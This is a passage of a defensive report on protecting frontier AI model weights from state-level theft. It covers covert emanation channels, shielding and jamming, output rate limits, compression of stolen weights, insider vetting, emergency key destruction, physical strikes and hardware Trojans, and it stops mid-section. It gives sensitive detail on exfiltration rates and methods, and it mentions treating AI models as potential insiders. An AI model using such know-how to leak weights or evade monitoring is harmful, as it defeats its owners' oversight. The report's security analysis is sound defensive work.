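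*SmartAttack* (2025) lists similar types of channel, and researchers keep finding new ways to use them. *SPECTER* (2026), for example, sends data by switching the power to a computer's USB ports. The signal still leaves as radio waves or as a change in the state of a connected device, so blocking those paths also stops this method. MIRI's study claims that there are finitely many independent physical paths and that a defender can cover them all. Its author calls this a strong claim and asks for criticism.

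### The limit set by signal and noise

A formula known as the Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of any such channel:

*C* = *B* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the rate in bits per second, *B* the width of the frequency band in hertz, *S* the power of the signal at the receiver and *N* the power of the noise in that band. A wider band lets the sender change the signal more often, and a stronger signal lets the receiver distinguish more levels at each change.

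Engineers express such power ratios in decibels. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten, so a signal 20 decibels below the noise has a hundredth of its power.

MIRI works out what it would take to hold a band 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second. The formula becomes

1,000 = 1,000,000,000 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *S*/*N*)

so the logarithm has to be one millionth, and

*S*/*N* = 2<sup>0.000001</sup> − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

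The signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, or about 62 decibels below it. If the noise is even across the whole gigahertz, concentrating the same power in a narrower band does not help the attacker, because the loss of bandwidth cancels the improvement in the signal-to-noise ratio. However, the attacker can transmit in any gap in the noise.

The theorem applies to every attacker, including one with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. But the defender must know how strong the signal could be, and a well-hidden transmitter may be more powerful than expected. The limit also applies to each path separately. Suppose a site has 100 groups of racks, each holding a copy of the weights and leaking 5 kilobits per second. If every group sends a different part of the file, the total is 500 kilobits per second, and a terabyte leaves in about six months instead of 51 years.

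### Shielding against radio

NSA 94-106 is an NSA specification for enclosures that block radio waves. According to MIRI, tests suggest that some enclosures designed to meet it weaken signals between 100 megahertz and 10 gigahertz by about 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.

Without shielding, a signal that reaches a receiver 1,000 times stronger than the noise, in a band 25 megahertz wide, can carry at most about 250 million bits per second under the Shannon–Hartley theorem. Shielding of 100 decibels lowers that maximum to about 4 bits per second. A hidden transmitter 1,000 times as powerful would raise it to about 3,600, so the defender still has to look for transmitters.

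Signals usually escape a shielded enclosure through its doors, vents and cable openings rather than through the metal. MIRI calculates that an 800-megahertz signal loses about 9 decibels in every 7 micrometres of mild steel, so even a sheet one millimetre thick should block it. An AI rack needs large openings for power, cooling and optical links, which makes 100 decibels of shielding difficult to achieve.

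Thiergart and colleagues require shielding around the rooms of an SL5 site, following the NSA's TEMPEST guidance, and forbid wireless devices inside. The systems that handle weights also need racks that meet NSA 94-106, though the draft doesn't decide whether to require the full specification or a reduced one. It also doesn't decide how to separate shared power, cooling and fire-suppression systems, which could carry signals out of a room even if its radio shielding were perfect.

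### Jamming and listening

MIRI proposes cheaper sheet-metal enclosures, each holding eight NVIDIA racks. Cables, air and water pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends, and more sheet metal separates the racks. This design would probably provide less than 100 decibels of shielding, so a jammer inside the enclosure adds random radio noise that the attacker cannot predict and subtract. The metal also keeps the noise from interfering with equipment outside.

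Sensors then monitor for unauthorized signals, which forces the attacker to transmit weakly. The jammer could drown out the sensors too, but the defender controls both and can switch the jammer off for moments too short for the attacker to react. The defender can also give the sensors the exact noise signal the jammer produces, so they can subtract it. Ordinary radios have removed 39 decibels of noise this way.

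In MIRI's formula, the combined effect is

*S*/*N* ≤ *P* × *a* / *J*

where *P* is the strongest signal that would escape detection, *a* the fraction that gets through the shielding and *J* the power of the jamming. If the sensors catch anything stronger than a thousandth of the jamming, they contribute 30 of the 62 decibels in the earlier example, and the shielding has to provide the other 32.

This calculation works for a receiver exposed to the jamming at full strength, such as one in a neighbouring rack with its own jammer. For a receiver outside the enclosure, the metal weakens the jamming as much as the signal, so their ratio stays the same and the defender cannot simply add the decibels from both defences. The defender would need to test a prototype to find out how much jamming helps there.

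### Power, water, sound and light

**Power cables.** A filter can pass the mains current and block higher frequencies, but commercial TEMPEST filters typically pass kilohertz frequencies too, because a filter that cut off just above the mains frequency would waste too much power. According to MIRI, a 10-kilohertz band can carry 10,000 bits per second if the signal is as strong as the noise, and about 67,000 if it is a hundred times stronger. Eight racks have 64 power cables, which together could carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. At the higher rate, sending out a terabyte would take about three weeks.

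Filters alone are therefore not enough. MIRI suggests adding known random noise to each cable and checking for any other signal. It expects this to reduce the limit to tens of bits per second per cable, or a few kilobits per second for all 64 cables.

**Cooling water.** Water and its pipes can carry sound and electrical signals. Connecting the water and pipes to the enclosure's metal wall drains away the electrical signals. To stop sound, MIRI proposes letting the water fall through air into a transparent tank, which also makes it hard to hide a cable in the pipe. This is simple in principle, but eight racks of the kind described earlier would need about 16 litres of water per second. MIRI does not discuss how the tank would affect the cooling system's reliability.

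**Sound.** Vibration-damping mounts under the racks and air gaps between them interrupt the path of sound through solid materials. Sheet metal blocks most ultrasound in air. An ultrasonic transmitter has to be exposed to the air to work well and has no legitimate purpose in a server, so an inspector has a good chance of finding it.

**Optical links.** A monitored fibre may still carry hidden data, for instance at a wavelength the monitoring equipment does not detect, or in small changes to the light's timing or polarisation. The defender can prevent this by converting the light into electrical data at the boundary and using a trusted transmitter to send that data on as new light. Only the data gets through, but this includes any information the sender has hidden in it.

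### What the estimate is worth

MIRI estimates that parts for eight racks would cost about $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the equipment's value at an assumed $4 million per rack. The estimate comes from a three-week desk study, and nobody has built or attacked a prototype. The power filters are probably the largest expense, but manufacturers mostly make them by hand to order, so MIRI could only guess at their price in mass production.

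The range also cannot cover full optical conversion for large training runs. MIRI estimates that this would need hundreds of fast transceivers per group and cost a single-digit percentage of the servers' price. Even 1 per cent of the servers' $32 million price is $320,000, more than twice the upper end of the range. Conversion is much cheaper for a group that only runs finished models, because such a group needs just a few links to the rest of the building.

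Guards and inspections cost extra. Taking apart ten racks could destroy $40 million of equipment. If the attacker has altered 1 per cent of the racks, a random sample of ten has a 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10 per cent, chance of including at least one altered rack. Smaller components cost less to destroy, and MIRI suggests concentrating on those most likely to hide something. Its author is unsure whether inspectors or a state's concealment experts would have the advantage.

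MIRI's design assumes a covert attacker who owns the building, lets inspectors monitor it, and loses if caught once. The design allows a leak of a few kilobits per second because a link that slow is useless for training a model across isolated groups of chips. An attacker trying to steal weights from a guarded site may not care about being discovered afterwards. But the defender of that site controls the walls, cables and water supply, and the attacker has to smuggle in any hidden equipment.

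### Limits on the authorised link

Blocking every hidden channel achieves little if the weights can leave over the normal network. The SL5 draft therefore places the systems that handle weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. The draft's hardware limit on outgoing data applies at the enclave's boundary, so an intruder who takes over the servers cannot raise it.

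The draft sets no specific number. An operator could start from

*R* = *W* / (*k* × *T*)

where *R* is the maximum rate, *W* the size of the weights in bits, *k* how many times the attacker can compress them and *T* how long the theft should take. To make the theft of one terabyte take ten years, the limit would have to be about 25,000 bits per second without compression. If the attacker can compress the weights sixteenfold, it falls to about 1,600. That is enough for about 33 words of uncompressed text per second, shared among everyone using the enclave.

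In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that operators save capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from what they send, combining results and doing more of the processing inside the enclave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A speculative alternative is for the sites to exchange updates once a day on drives carried between them.

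Such a limit suits a laboratory that mainly uses its best model for internal research, which is the draft's main scenario, but not a large public service. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or about 3 terabytes a day in total. The model it assumes takes up 3.6 terabytes, so the service's legitimate output would match the size of the weights in little more than a day. A limit on total output would therefore not protect the weights, and the defender would have to restrict how much data any one user can receive. This partly explains why RAND's experts disagreed so sharply about such limits.

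Even if all the data is encrypted, malicious software can still leak information to someone watching the network by varying the size of the packets or the pauses between them. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with a programmable network card that controls everything the server sends. The card sends encrypted packets of fixed size at fixed intervals, and fills them with dummy data when the server has nothing to send, so an observer sees the same pattern whatever the software does.

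This increased the time needed to fine-tune (further train) two language models by only 2.1 to 4.1 per cent, because traffic between machines is already regular during fine-tuning. The card does not stop software from hiding secrets in data addressed to an authorised recipient who works for the attacker. Lee and colleagues also assume that the hardware and the building can be trusted. An intruder could bypass the system by installing a second network card, so it needs regular physical inspection.

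### What still gets through

The table shows how long it takes to send different secrets off the site at three data rates. The 5-kilobit rate is in the range that MIRI would tolerate, and the 300-kilobit rate is BitJabber's maximum. A 70-gigabyte file holds the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each.

| Bits per second | 256-bit key | Ten pages of text | 70 gigabytes | 1 terabyte |
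|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.05 seconds | 48 seconds | 3.5 years | 51 years |
| 300,000 | Under 0.001 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 22 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 6.5 days | 93 days |

At 5 kilobits per second, the weights are fairly safe, but a key could leak in a twentieth of a second and a description of a new training method in under a minute. No practical limit would prevent such small leaks. Even the magnetic channel that passes through a metal cage could transmit a key in about six seconds, and the heat channel could do it in 32 hours.

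A stolen decryption key is useless without the encrypted weights, which are as large as the unencrypted ones and so subject to the same limit on data leaving the site. The limit therefore still protects the weights after the key leaks, unless a copy of the encrypted file is elsewhere, such as on a cloud server or a lost backup drive. A stolen attestation key is more dangerous, because the attacker can use it to get the weights from their owner. Research ideas have no second barrier like encryption, since anyone who receives the text can use it.

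### Compression, copying from outputs and smuggled drives

A thief can compress a model's weights much further than its operators do, because the operators need the model to run efficiently, while the thief can repair the damage later with additional training. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, reducing it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. This is about fourteenfold compression, although they describe it as sixteenfold. After additional training, the compressed model scored 54.9 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. This training used about 0.01 per cent as much data as the original training.

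It is uncertain how well this would work on a frontier model. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and mention a possible factor of 160 for a model with 70 billion parameters. They base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and did not fully test that model's abilities. But when they compressed a model with 7 billion parameters about tenfold, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, though they used only a twentieth as much data for the repair.

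A defender should still plan for substantial compression. Sixteenfold compression would reduce the time to steal a terabyte at 5 kilobits per second from 51 years to a little over three, and 160-fold compression would reduce it to less than four months.

Compression also makes the defender less likely to notice the theft in time. Brown and colleagues model an attacker who hides weights in a small part of the answers from a public service and has a 0.1 per cent chance of being discovered each day. Under their assumptions for a text-only service, stealing the uncompressed model would take about 6,000 days, and the attacker's chance of staying undetected would be 0.999<sup>6000</sup>, or about 0.2 per cent. With 32-fold compression, which they call extreme, the theft would take 188 days and that chance would rise to 83 per cent. If the service also sent each user one image a day, the attacker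 could extract the compressed weights in about four days.

Attempts in the paper to make weights harder to compress raised the attacker's cost by only 3 to 10 per cent. A hidden watermark worked better, although it can only help investigators trace a theft, not recover the weights. It records when and where a copy was in use, and it survived further training in the experiments, but the researchers did not test deliberate attempts to remove it.

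Instead of stealing the weights, an attacker can train another model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. A limit on outgoing data reduces the number of answers the attacker can collect, but 5 kilobits per second still allows more than three billion words a year. Brown and colleagues note that models copied this way usually perform significantly worse than the original. Thiergart and colleagues still count a model's outputs among the assets that need protection, so an operator has to control who receives them as well as how fast they leave.

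Smuggled storage avoids the network. Someone who carries out a one-terabyte drive once a year moves as much data as a hidden channel running continuously at 250,000 bits per second. The SL5 draft's rule for large transfers means some drives will leave legitimately. If an attacker steals one of these, encryption protects the data only while the key stays secret, and even a slow hidden channel can leak the key. The operator can reduce the risk by giving each drive its own key and guarding the drives in transit as closely as the servers they came from.

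## Guarded buildings, staff and emergency destruction

Memory encryption, tamper-responding enclosures and limits on outgoing data work better when an attacker has only a few minutes near the machines. Walls, guards and rules for staff are supposed to keep that time short in a building the defender controls.

### Rooms built for state secrets

Thiergart and colleagues base the building rules in their SL5 draft (version 0.1, March 2026) on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' standard for rooms where they handle their most sensitive material. Every system with network access to the protected weights must be in such a room, which the draft calls a Red Zone. Its walls, floor and ceiling must form a closed, soundproofed shell, normally without windows, and pipes and ducts must not leave gaps. The network may extend to offices in other cities, so engineers would not have to move to the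 data centre, but those offices would have to be built to the same standard.

People enter a Red Zone through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. Sensors check that nobody has followed an authorised person in, and a stolen badge alone does not open the doors. Fences and checks further out should detect an intruder before they reach the vestibule.

Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including the manufacturer's repair technicians, needs a constant escort who logs what they do. These rules require a lot of staff. A rack of 72 accelerators has roughly ten hardware interruptions a year. If each needed a visit, a site with 1,000 racks would have about 27 escorted repairs a day.

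### Guards against the clock

Under ICD 705, guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm if staff lock secret material in approved containers when they leave, and 5 minutes if the material stays out in the room. Staff can't lock a running server in a safe, so 5 minutes is the more sensible limit for a data hall.

The guards arrive in time if

*d* + *a* > *r*

where *d* is the time the intruder needs to get from the first alarm to the server, *a* the time the attack takes and *r* the guards' response time. Suppose an intruder needs four minutes to get through the last door and open a rack, then carries out TEE.fail in the three minutes that Schneier reports. Guards who respond within 5 minutes catch the intruder at work, while guards who take 15 arrive eight minutes too late. With the longer time for TEE.fail in Ritual's review, about 15 minutes, both would arrive in time. The glitching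 attack on AMD processors, with almost four hours of preparation for each server, is hopeless under either limit.

These figures come from researchers who didn't have to avoid guards, and a state's team could get faster by practising on an identical server. The intruder would usually have to switch the server off to attach a device to its memory, and the operator should notice the shutdown. Pulling out a storage drive takes much less time.

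The intruder may also leave behind a device that operates later. The guards then have to arrive before the intruder finishes installing it, or the operator has to inspect every machine the intruder could have reached. Alarms also don't protect against people who are authorized to be there.

### Recruited insiders

The draft has five levels, the lowest for staff with ordinary company access and the highest for custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the American government's form for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the candidate and people who know them. It repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

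Vetting can miss an untrustworthy employee, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit one who has already passed. Thiergart and colleagues therefore also want two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, at least one of them a custodian. The system can enforce this by splitting a key between them.

In Nevo's example of 50 employees who each have a 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one is disloyal is about 64 per cent. If a theft takes two people, the chance that at least two are disloyal is

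1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98<sup>49</sup> ≈ 26 per cent

With only ten employees, it falls to 1.6 per cent. Giving fewer people access therefore helps more than adding a second signature, and doing both helps far more than either alone.

Rotating the pairs also helps. If two of the 50 are disloyal and a roster pairs people at random, the chance that any given pair is those two is 1 in 1,225. With one pair on each of three daily shifts, the two would wait a little over a year on average for a shift together. An OC5 operation lasts years, so the people running it could wait that long.

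The calculation also assumes that disloyalty is random, but a state chooses whom to approach, and may threaten their relatives at home or recruit the person who writes the roster. The second person also has to understand what the first is doing, and a guard who has never seen the inside of a server will not recognise an interposer.

The rules protect research secrets less well than weights, because people can remember ideas after they leave. Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip designs. She also wants operators to treat AI models as a new kind of insider. Two-person approval and the limit on outgoing data apply to models too, but vetting does not.

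### Can a company do the vetting?

Thiergart and colleagues describe their scheme as the strongest version of government clearance that a private company can feasibly run, but they are not sure it is strong enough. A company can use only sources legally open to it, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. The draft leaves open whether SL5 requires the government to take part, through classified contracts, shared information or new laws.

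*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, concludes that AI laboratories face state threats that no single company can handle. It calls for governments to share classified intelligence with the laboratories and help develop vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses this interest.

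Giving everyone a government clearance would cause other problems. Thiergart says the American process is too slow for the industry, and that many technical staff, some of them hard to replace, are not American citizens. She also thinks the strict separation of information that usually comes with clearances would reduce productivity too much. These are her impressions from working with the companies.

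Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that AI laboratories adapt the "technology control plans" that companies in other industries have long used to manage which foreign employees can see export-controlled technology. With government help, laboratories could make vetting one part of these plans without excluding foreign researchers.

The government's main advantage in vetting staff is its access to information. A private investigator can find debts or a false CV, but cannot check whether a candidate's name appears in intercepted messages from a foreign intelligence service. This is a strong reason to involve the state when defending against OC5. But government clearance does not guarantee that someone is trustworthy. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow from inside the CIA, and Edward Snowden both had clearance. The two-person rule and a short access list are therefore necessary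 whoever does the vetting.

In the government's system, an outside authority approves a secure room. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief or site manager gives that approval, and the draft asks whether this provides meaningful assurance. A manager whose employer is waiting to open a data centre has a reason to be lenient.

### A data centre with almost nobody inside

The other way to reduce insider risk is to design a site that needs few people. RAND takes this approach in its August 2026 design for a secure inference data centre, which runs only finished models.

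The design divides the system into strictly separate partitions. Some of the links between them are data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no hardware for sending anything back. If questions enter through one diode, an intruder who takes over the machines inside cannot use that link to send out the weights. The answers must leave through another link, where the defender can concentrate checks and rate limits.

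The protocols that connect the partitions are formally verified, meaning their designers prove mathematically that the protocols follow their specification for every possible input. This is stronger than testing, which covers only the cases someone tries. But the proof doesn't rule out a mistake in the specification or an altered chip.

The slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describe similar choices. Comer works at RAND, although the slides do not mention RAND's report. Comer and Young began with the steps needed to run a model and removed everything they could do without. This left a special-purpose site with fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and minimal staff. It works intermittently, and its users have to accept delays. They compare it to a factory, and see limited benefit in adding more controls to a general-purpose data centre.

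These restrictions rule out many uses. A site with no networking can't serve a chatbot to millions of people or let a model search the web. Fixed software gives an attacker less to exploit and fewer updates to tamper with, but a flaw discovered after construction may go unfixed for a long time. Installing a newer model also means bringing new data into the site under guard. RAND recommends its design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would not suit the laboratories' own research, where staff constantly change the code and train new models.

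### How far existing sites are from this

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing Security Level 2 or reaching Level 3, and that a few advanced ones might have started on Level 4, though she stressed that nobody had published this. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study with input from 21 experts, concludes that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. One reason is that a company pays for its own security but bears only part of the damage from a theft, so it tends to spend too little.

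Operators who want to do better have no complete standard to follow. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from another American think tank, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models, which none of them were written for. Outside classified settings, the standards rarely recommend enough protection against radio and other emissions, and they do not adequately cover checkpoints. Operators save these copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a failure, but a thief could carry one away.

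NIST, the American standards agency, has begun to fill the gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) sets out its first draft, SP 800-239, which covers only the computing environment. The draft leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling controls, the supply chain and staff to a separate initiative, though these are most of the subjects that matter against an attacker with physical access.

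Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, which shows that the companies are interested, but not that they endorse the draft or meet its requirements. The group behind it wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A shielded, soundproof hall takes longer than that to build, so the first draft concentrates on construction, hardware and organisation. IAPS also points out that adding protection to a finished building costs more than including it from the start, and companies are now building at record speed.

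### When the attacker takes the site

Guards can hold off a few intruders, but not an army. IAPS expects companies to build many AI data centres outside the West, partly because of energy shortages and slow permits at home, and considers these sites especially vulnerable. A host government could also send in police with a court order. If staff are about to lose control of a site, they have to destroy its secrets first.

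Emergency destruction went wrong in 2001. On 1 April, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. The 24 crew had less than an hour to destroy their equipment and papers. They threw some material out of the aircraft and attacked equipment with an axe, but a good deal of secret material survived. China kept the aircraft for three months and returned it in pieces. American investigators later found that the crew had too little training in emergency destruction.

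An AI data centre contains far more equipment to destroy than an aircraft does. If breaking one accelerator took a minute, 100 people would need almost 17 hours to break 100,000. Staff should therefore erase the keys first, which takes a fraction of a second if the system stores them in a few known places. Next they should clear the accelerators' memory, where the weights may be in plaintext, and then cut the power. They can leave the encrypted files on the drives.

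The owner can also set up the site so that less depends on its staff. The servers can be made to fetch a new key from another country every few hours, so that the owner can stop sending keys if contact breaks off. If staff never have the keys, an attacker can't force them to reveal any. The old keys also need to expire and be erased from the machines automatically, for instance by the enclosures that erase keys on intrusion.

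Letting one person trigger emergency destruction would allow a single saboteur to stop the whole site. Requiring two people reduces that risk, but one of them may be missing when soldiers arrive. The EP-3 crew's experience suggests that staff need to practise, but operators will be reluctant to interrupt an expensive training run for a drill. Restoring the keys afterwards from a backup kept somewhere safe would at least limit the disruption.

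Even after a perfect erasure, the attacker still has the chips, and can run other models on them and extract the signing keys from their fuses. The owner therefore has to reject attestations from every chip at the lost site from then on.

### When the attacker destroys the site

An attacker who only wants to stop the work does not need to enter the building. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another came down near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and in some cases water from firefighting caused more damage. The sites had guards, fences, cameras and alarms, but these are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles.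 According to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), it was unclear whether Iran had deliberately targeted the data centres.

AWS spreads each region over at least three separate zones, so that others can take over if one fails. The zones are all within 100 kilometres of each other. Spacing them out this way protects a region against a fire or a power cut, but may not protect it in a war. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions and restore it from backups there.

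In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline. Two days later, Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data. These were general cloud facilities, and nobody has reported the loss of a frontier model. But an AI company that kept its only checkpoint at such a site could have lost months of training.

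Encryption can keep data confidential even after a site is lost, because the defender only has to keep a small key from the attacker. It cannot protect availability, which depends on working machines, electricity and cooling that an explosion can destroy.

Copies elsewhere can save the data if a site is destroyed, but they create more places to steal it from. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of destruction and a 5 per cent chance of theft, all independent. With readable copies at three sites, the chance of losing all of them falls to about 0.01 per cent, but the chance that someone steals at least one rises to 14 per cent. Storing encrypted backups at many sites and the keys at only a few well-guarded ones avoids most of the added theft risk.

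If a limit on outgoing data makes stealing a terabyte take ten years, a legitimate backup of that size takes just as long, so checkpoints have to leave the building on encrypted drives. If a courier collects them once a week, a strike can destroy up to a week of training progress.

Computing capacity is harder to back up than data. Running a finished model takes few accelerators, so the owner could soon do it elsewhere, at least for a few users, but resuming a large training run requires a second cluster. At the $4 million per rack that MIRI assumes, a spare for a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would cost about $890 million. It would also have to be far enough away that the same attacker could not destroy both.

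## Hardware altered before delivery

Guards, vetting and shielded rooms protect a server only after it arrives, and by then many companies have handled its parts. If a state has altered one of those parts, the defender's own staff will bring it past the guards and install it.

### From design files to the rack

An accelerator starts as code that describes what its circuits should do. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article from a blockchain research organisation, describes the steps that follow. Software from a handful of suppliers turns the code into a layout, a layered drawing of the whole chip. The layout consists largely of standard cells, small ready-made circuits from the library of the foundry, the factory that prints the layout onto silicon. As many as ten parties may then get access to the chip during steps such as packaging and testing.

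A member of the design team can add a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a signal. The Trojan might leak a key when a certain 64-bit number appears on an internal connection. A tester who tried a billion numbers per second would need up to 585 years to find that number. The NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025) describes designers as the most dangerous attackers because they know which inputs are rare enough to escape testing. Colleagues may notice the extra code in a review, but later inspection is little help because the finished chip matches its design files.

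**Foundry.** An attacker at the foundry has to change a finished layout, and the designer can look for the difference. Rekhi and colleagues therefore rate this threat lower, though *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025) calls added circuits at this stage the most versatile kind of attack. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person with access to the files could, without adding anything, swap a few standard cells for others from the same library.

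**Packaging and testing.** According to Rekhi and colleagues, nobody can insert a Trojan into the chip itself after packaging. But a corrupt testing company can approve chips it should reject.

**Key loading.** Some manufacturers generate a chip's secret key outside the chip and write it into the fuses. Whoever generates the key can keep a copy, and inspecting the chip would not reveal the copy. Flashbots prefers chips that generate their own keys from electrical noise, ideally after they reach the operator, and combine them with a second key derived from manufacturing variation. A hardware Trojan could still make these keys easier to guess.

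The company that assembles the server can add or replace components or change the firmware. BadRAM's altered memory module is an inexpensive example. IAPS also warns of tampering with cables, cooling and power systems, and considers parts made in China especially risky. It wants Western governments to find out which parts their data centres buy from China and move production to more trusted countries. The buyer can notice changes to a board only with a reliable record of what it should contain.

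During shipping, a carrier or customs office can give an attacker access to a finished server for a few hours. Seals can reveal tampering and couriers can prevent it when the server is going to the defender's own building. If the attacker owns the destination, it can make the same changes after delivery, so factory checks offer little protection without later inspections.

### Implants in embassy typewriters

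In 1983, the NSA learned that an allied country had found a sophisticated Soviet implant in its embassy's equipment. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history, describes the American response, Project GUNMAN. The NSA assumed that the Soviets had also targeted the United States, so it decided to replace the electronic equipment at the American embassy in Moscow and examine the old machines at home. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984, and most embassy staff believed they were simply getting an upgrade.

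Technicians X-rayed and dismantled the new equipment before it left, so they could recognise later changes. They sealed it in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy and fastened the packaging with microscopically marked staples. Light sensors recorded when anyone opened the trailers, and two couriers accompanied the shipment. About 10 tons of equipment went into the embassy and 11 tons came out.

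At NSA headquarters, about 25 people examined the old machines by eye, X-rayed them and compared the images with known standards. Many expected to find an implant in the cipher equipment. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits inside a metal bar. The next morning, his colleagues argued about whether this was an implant, because some typewriters had memory that could explain extra circuits. They concluded that it probably was, because there were so many circuits inside a metal bar.

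Six of the 44 typewriters in the shipment contained implants. Further searches in Moscow and at the consulate in Leningrad brought the total to 16, the earliest from 1976. The Selectric prints with a ball, which small arms turn to the right letter. The Soviets had put magnets in the arms, and sensors in the bar recorded which arms moved for each letter. The implant stored up to eight characters and then sent them in a short radio burst.

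NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. Soviet intelligence probably installed the implants while the typewriters were in customs. The Americans never found out who had used the affected typewriters, because the State Department destroyed its records every two years. An AI company would have the same problem if it kept no record of which servers had held which models and keys.

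An inspection in 1978 had missed the implants because the technician who X-rayed the embassy typewriters looked only at the motor and the parts that supplied its power. The early implants ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. Later versions drew power from the mains and needed a modified switch, which revealed one of them in 1984. The Americans might have kept missing the implants without their ally's tip, which gave them a reason to examine whole machines.

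### Network equipment intercepted in transit

The NSA has also altered other countries' equipment. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, a 2010 article in the agency's internal newsletter, describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets and took them to a secret location. There they installed "beacon implants", which contact the NSA once the equipment is running, then repacked the equipment and sent it on to the customer. The article became public in May 2014 through Edward Snowden's disclosures.

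The article calls these operations some of the most productive carried out by Tailored Access Operations, the NSA unit responsible. In one case, which targeted the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, a beacon made contact after several months and gave the NSA a way to explore the network. R&D World summarises *Der Spiegel* reports on the same unit's catalogue of devices, which included monitor cables modified to record what appears on the screen.

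Photographs showed NSA employees opening a box from the network equipment maker Cisco. According to Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015), Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company began shipping to false addresses to hide who the customer was. This may work for a few routers, but a company that orders thousands of AI racks for a well-known site can hardly hide their destination. It can instead have its own staff collect the racks and accompany them to the site.

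Press claims in 2018 that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on commercial server motherboards remain unproven. The companies concerned denied them, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. But GUNMAN and the NSA's interceptions are enough to show that states alter hardware before delivery.

### Scales, X-rays and infrared light

The cheapest inspections are weighing the equipment and looking at it. A server weighs tens of kilograms and a small implant less than a gram, so weighing makes sense only for small items such as cables. Even then, it misses an implant that replaces a part of similar weight. A visual check can find a broken seal or an extra component on a board, but the metal bar that hid Soviet bugs in US embassy typewriters looked solid to the naked eye.

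X-rays show what is inside a housing without damaging it. An inspector compares the image with one of a known good unit, as the NSA did with equipment from the Moscow embassy. This works best for boards and cables, where an added component is large enough to see. The comparison is only reliable if the reference unit is good, because units with the same implant look alike. Harmless differences also cause false alarms. The NSA often found that the embassy's equipment did not match its original diagrams, and modern manufacturers may change parts between batches.

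Chips are much harder to X-ray because their features are so small. Dorschel and colleagues note that methods with enough resolution have needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Flashbots describes a cheaper alternative called IRIS, which images the chip from behind with infrared light. The image shows where there are no transistors, because metal blocks the light, but it cannot show what the existing transistors do.

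IRIS could still reveal a Trojan that takes up extra space. For example, a circuit that waits for a particular 64-bit number needs more than 400 transistors, which Flashbots thinks may be enough to detect. But a swapped cell needs no extra space. IRIS also requires a clear view of the back of the chip, so the manufacturer could not cover that side with a tamper-detecting mesh before inspection.

### Comparing a chip with its design

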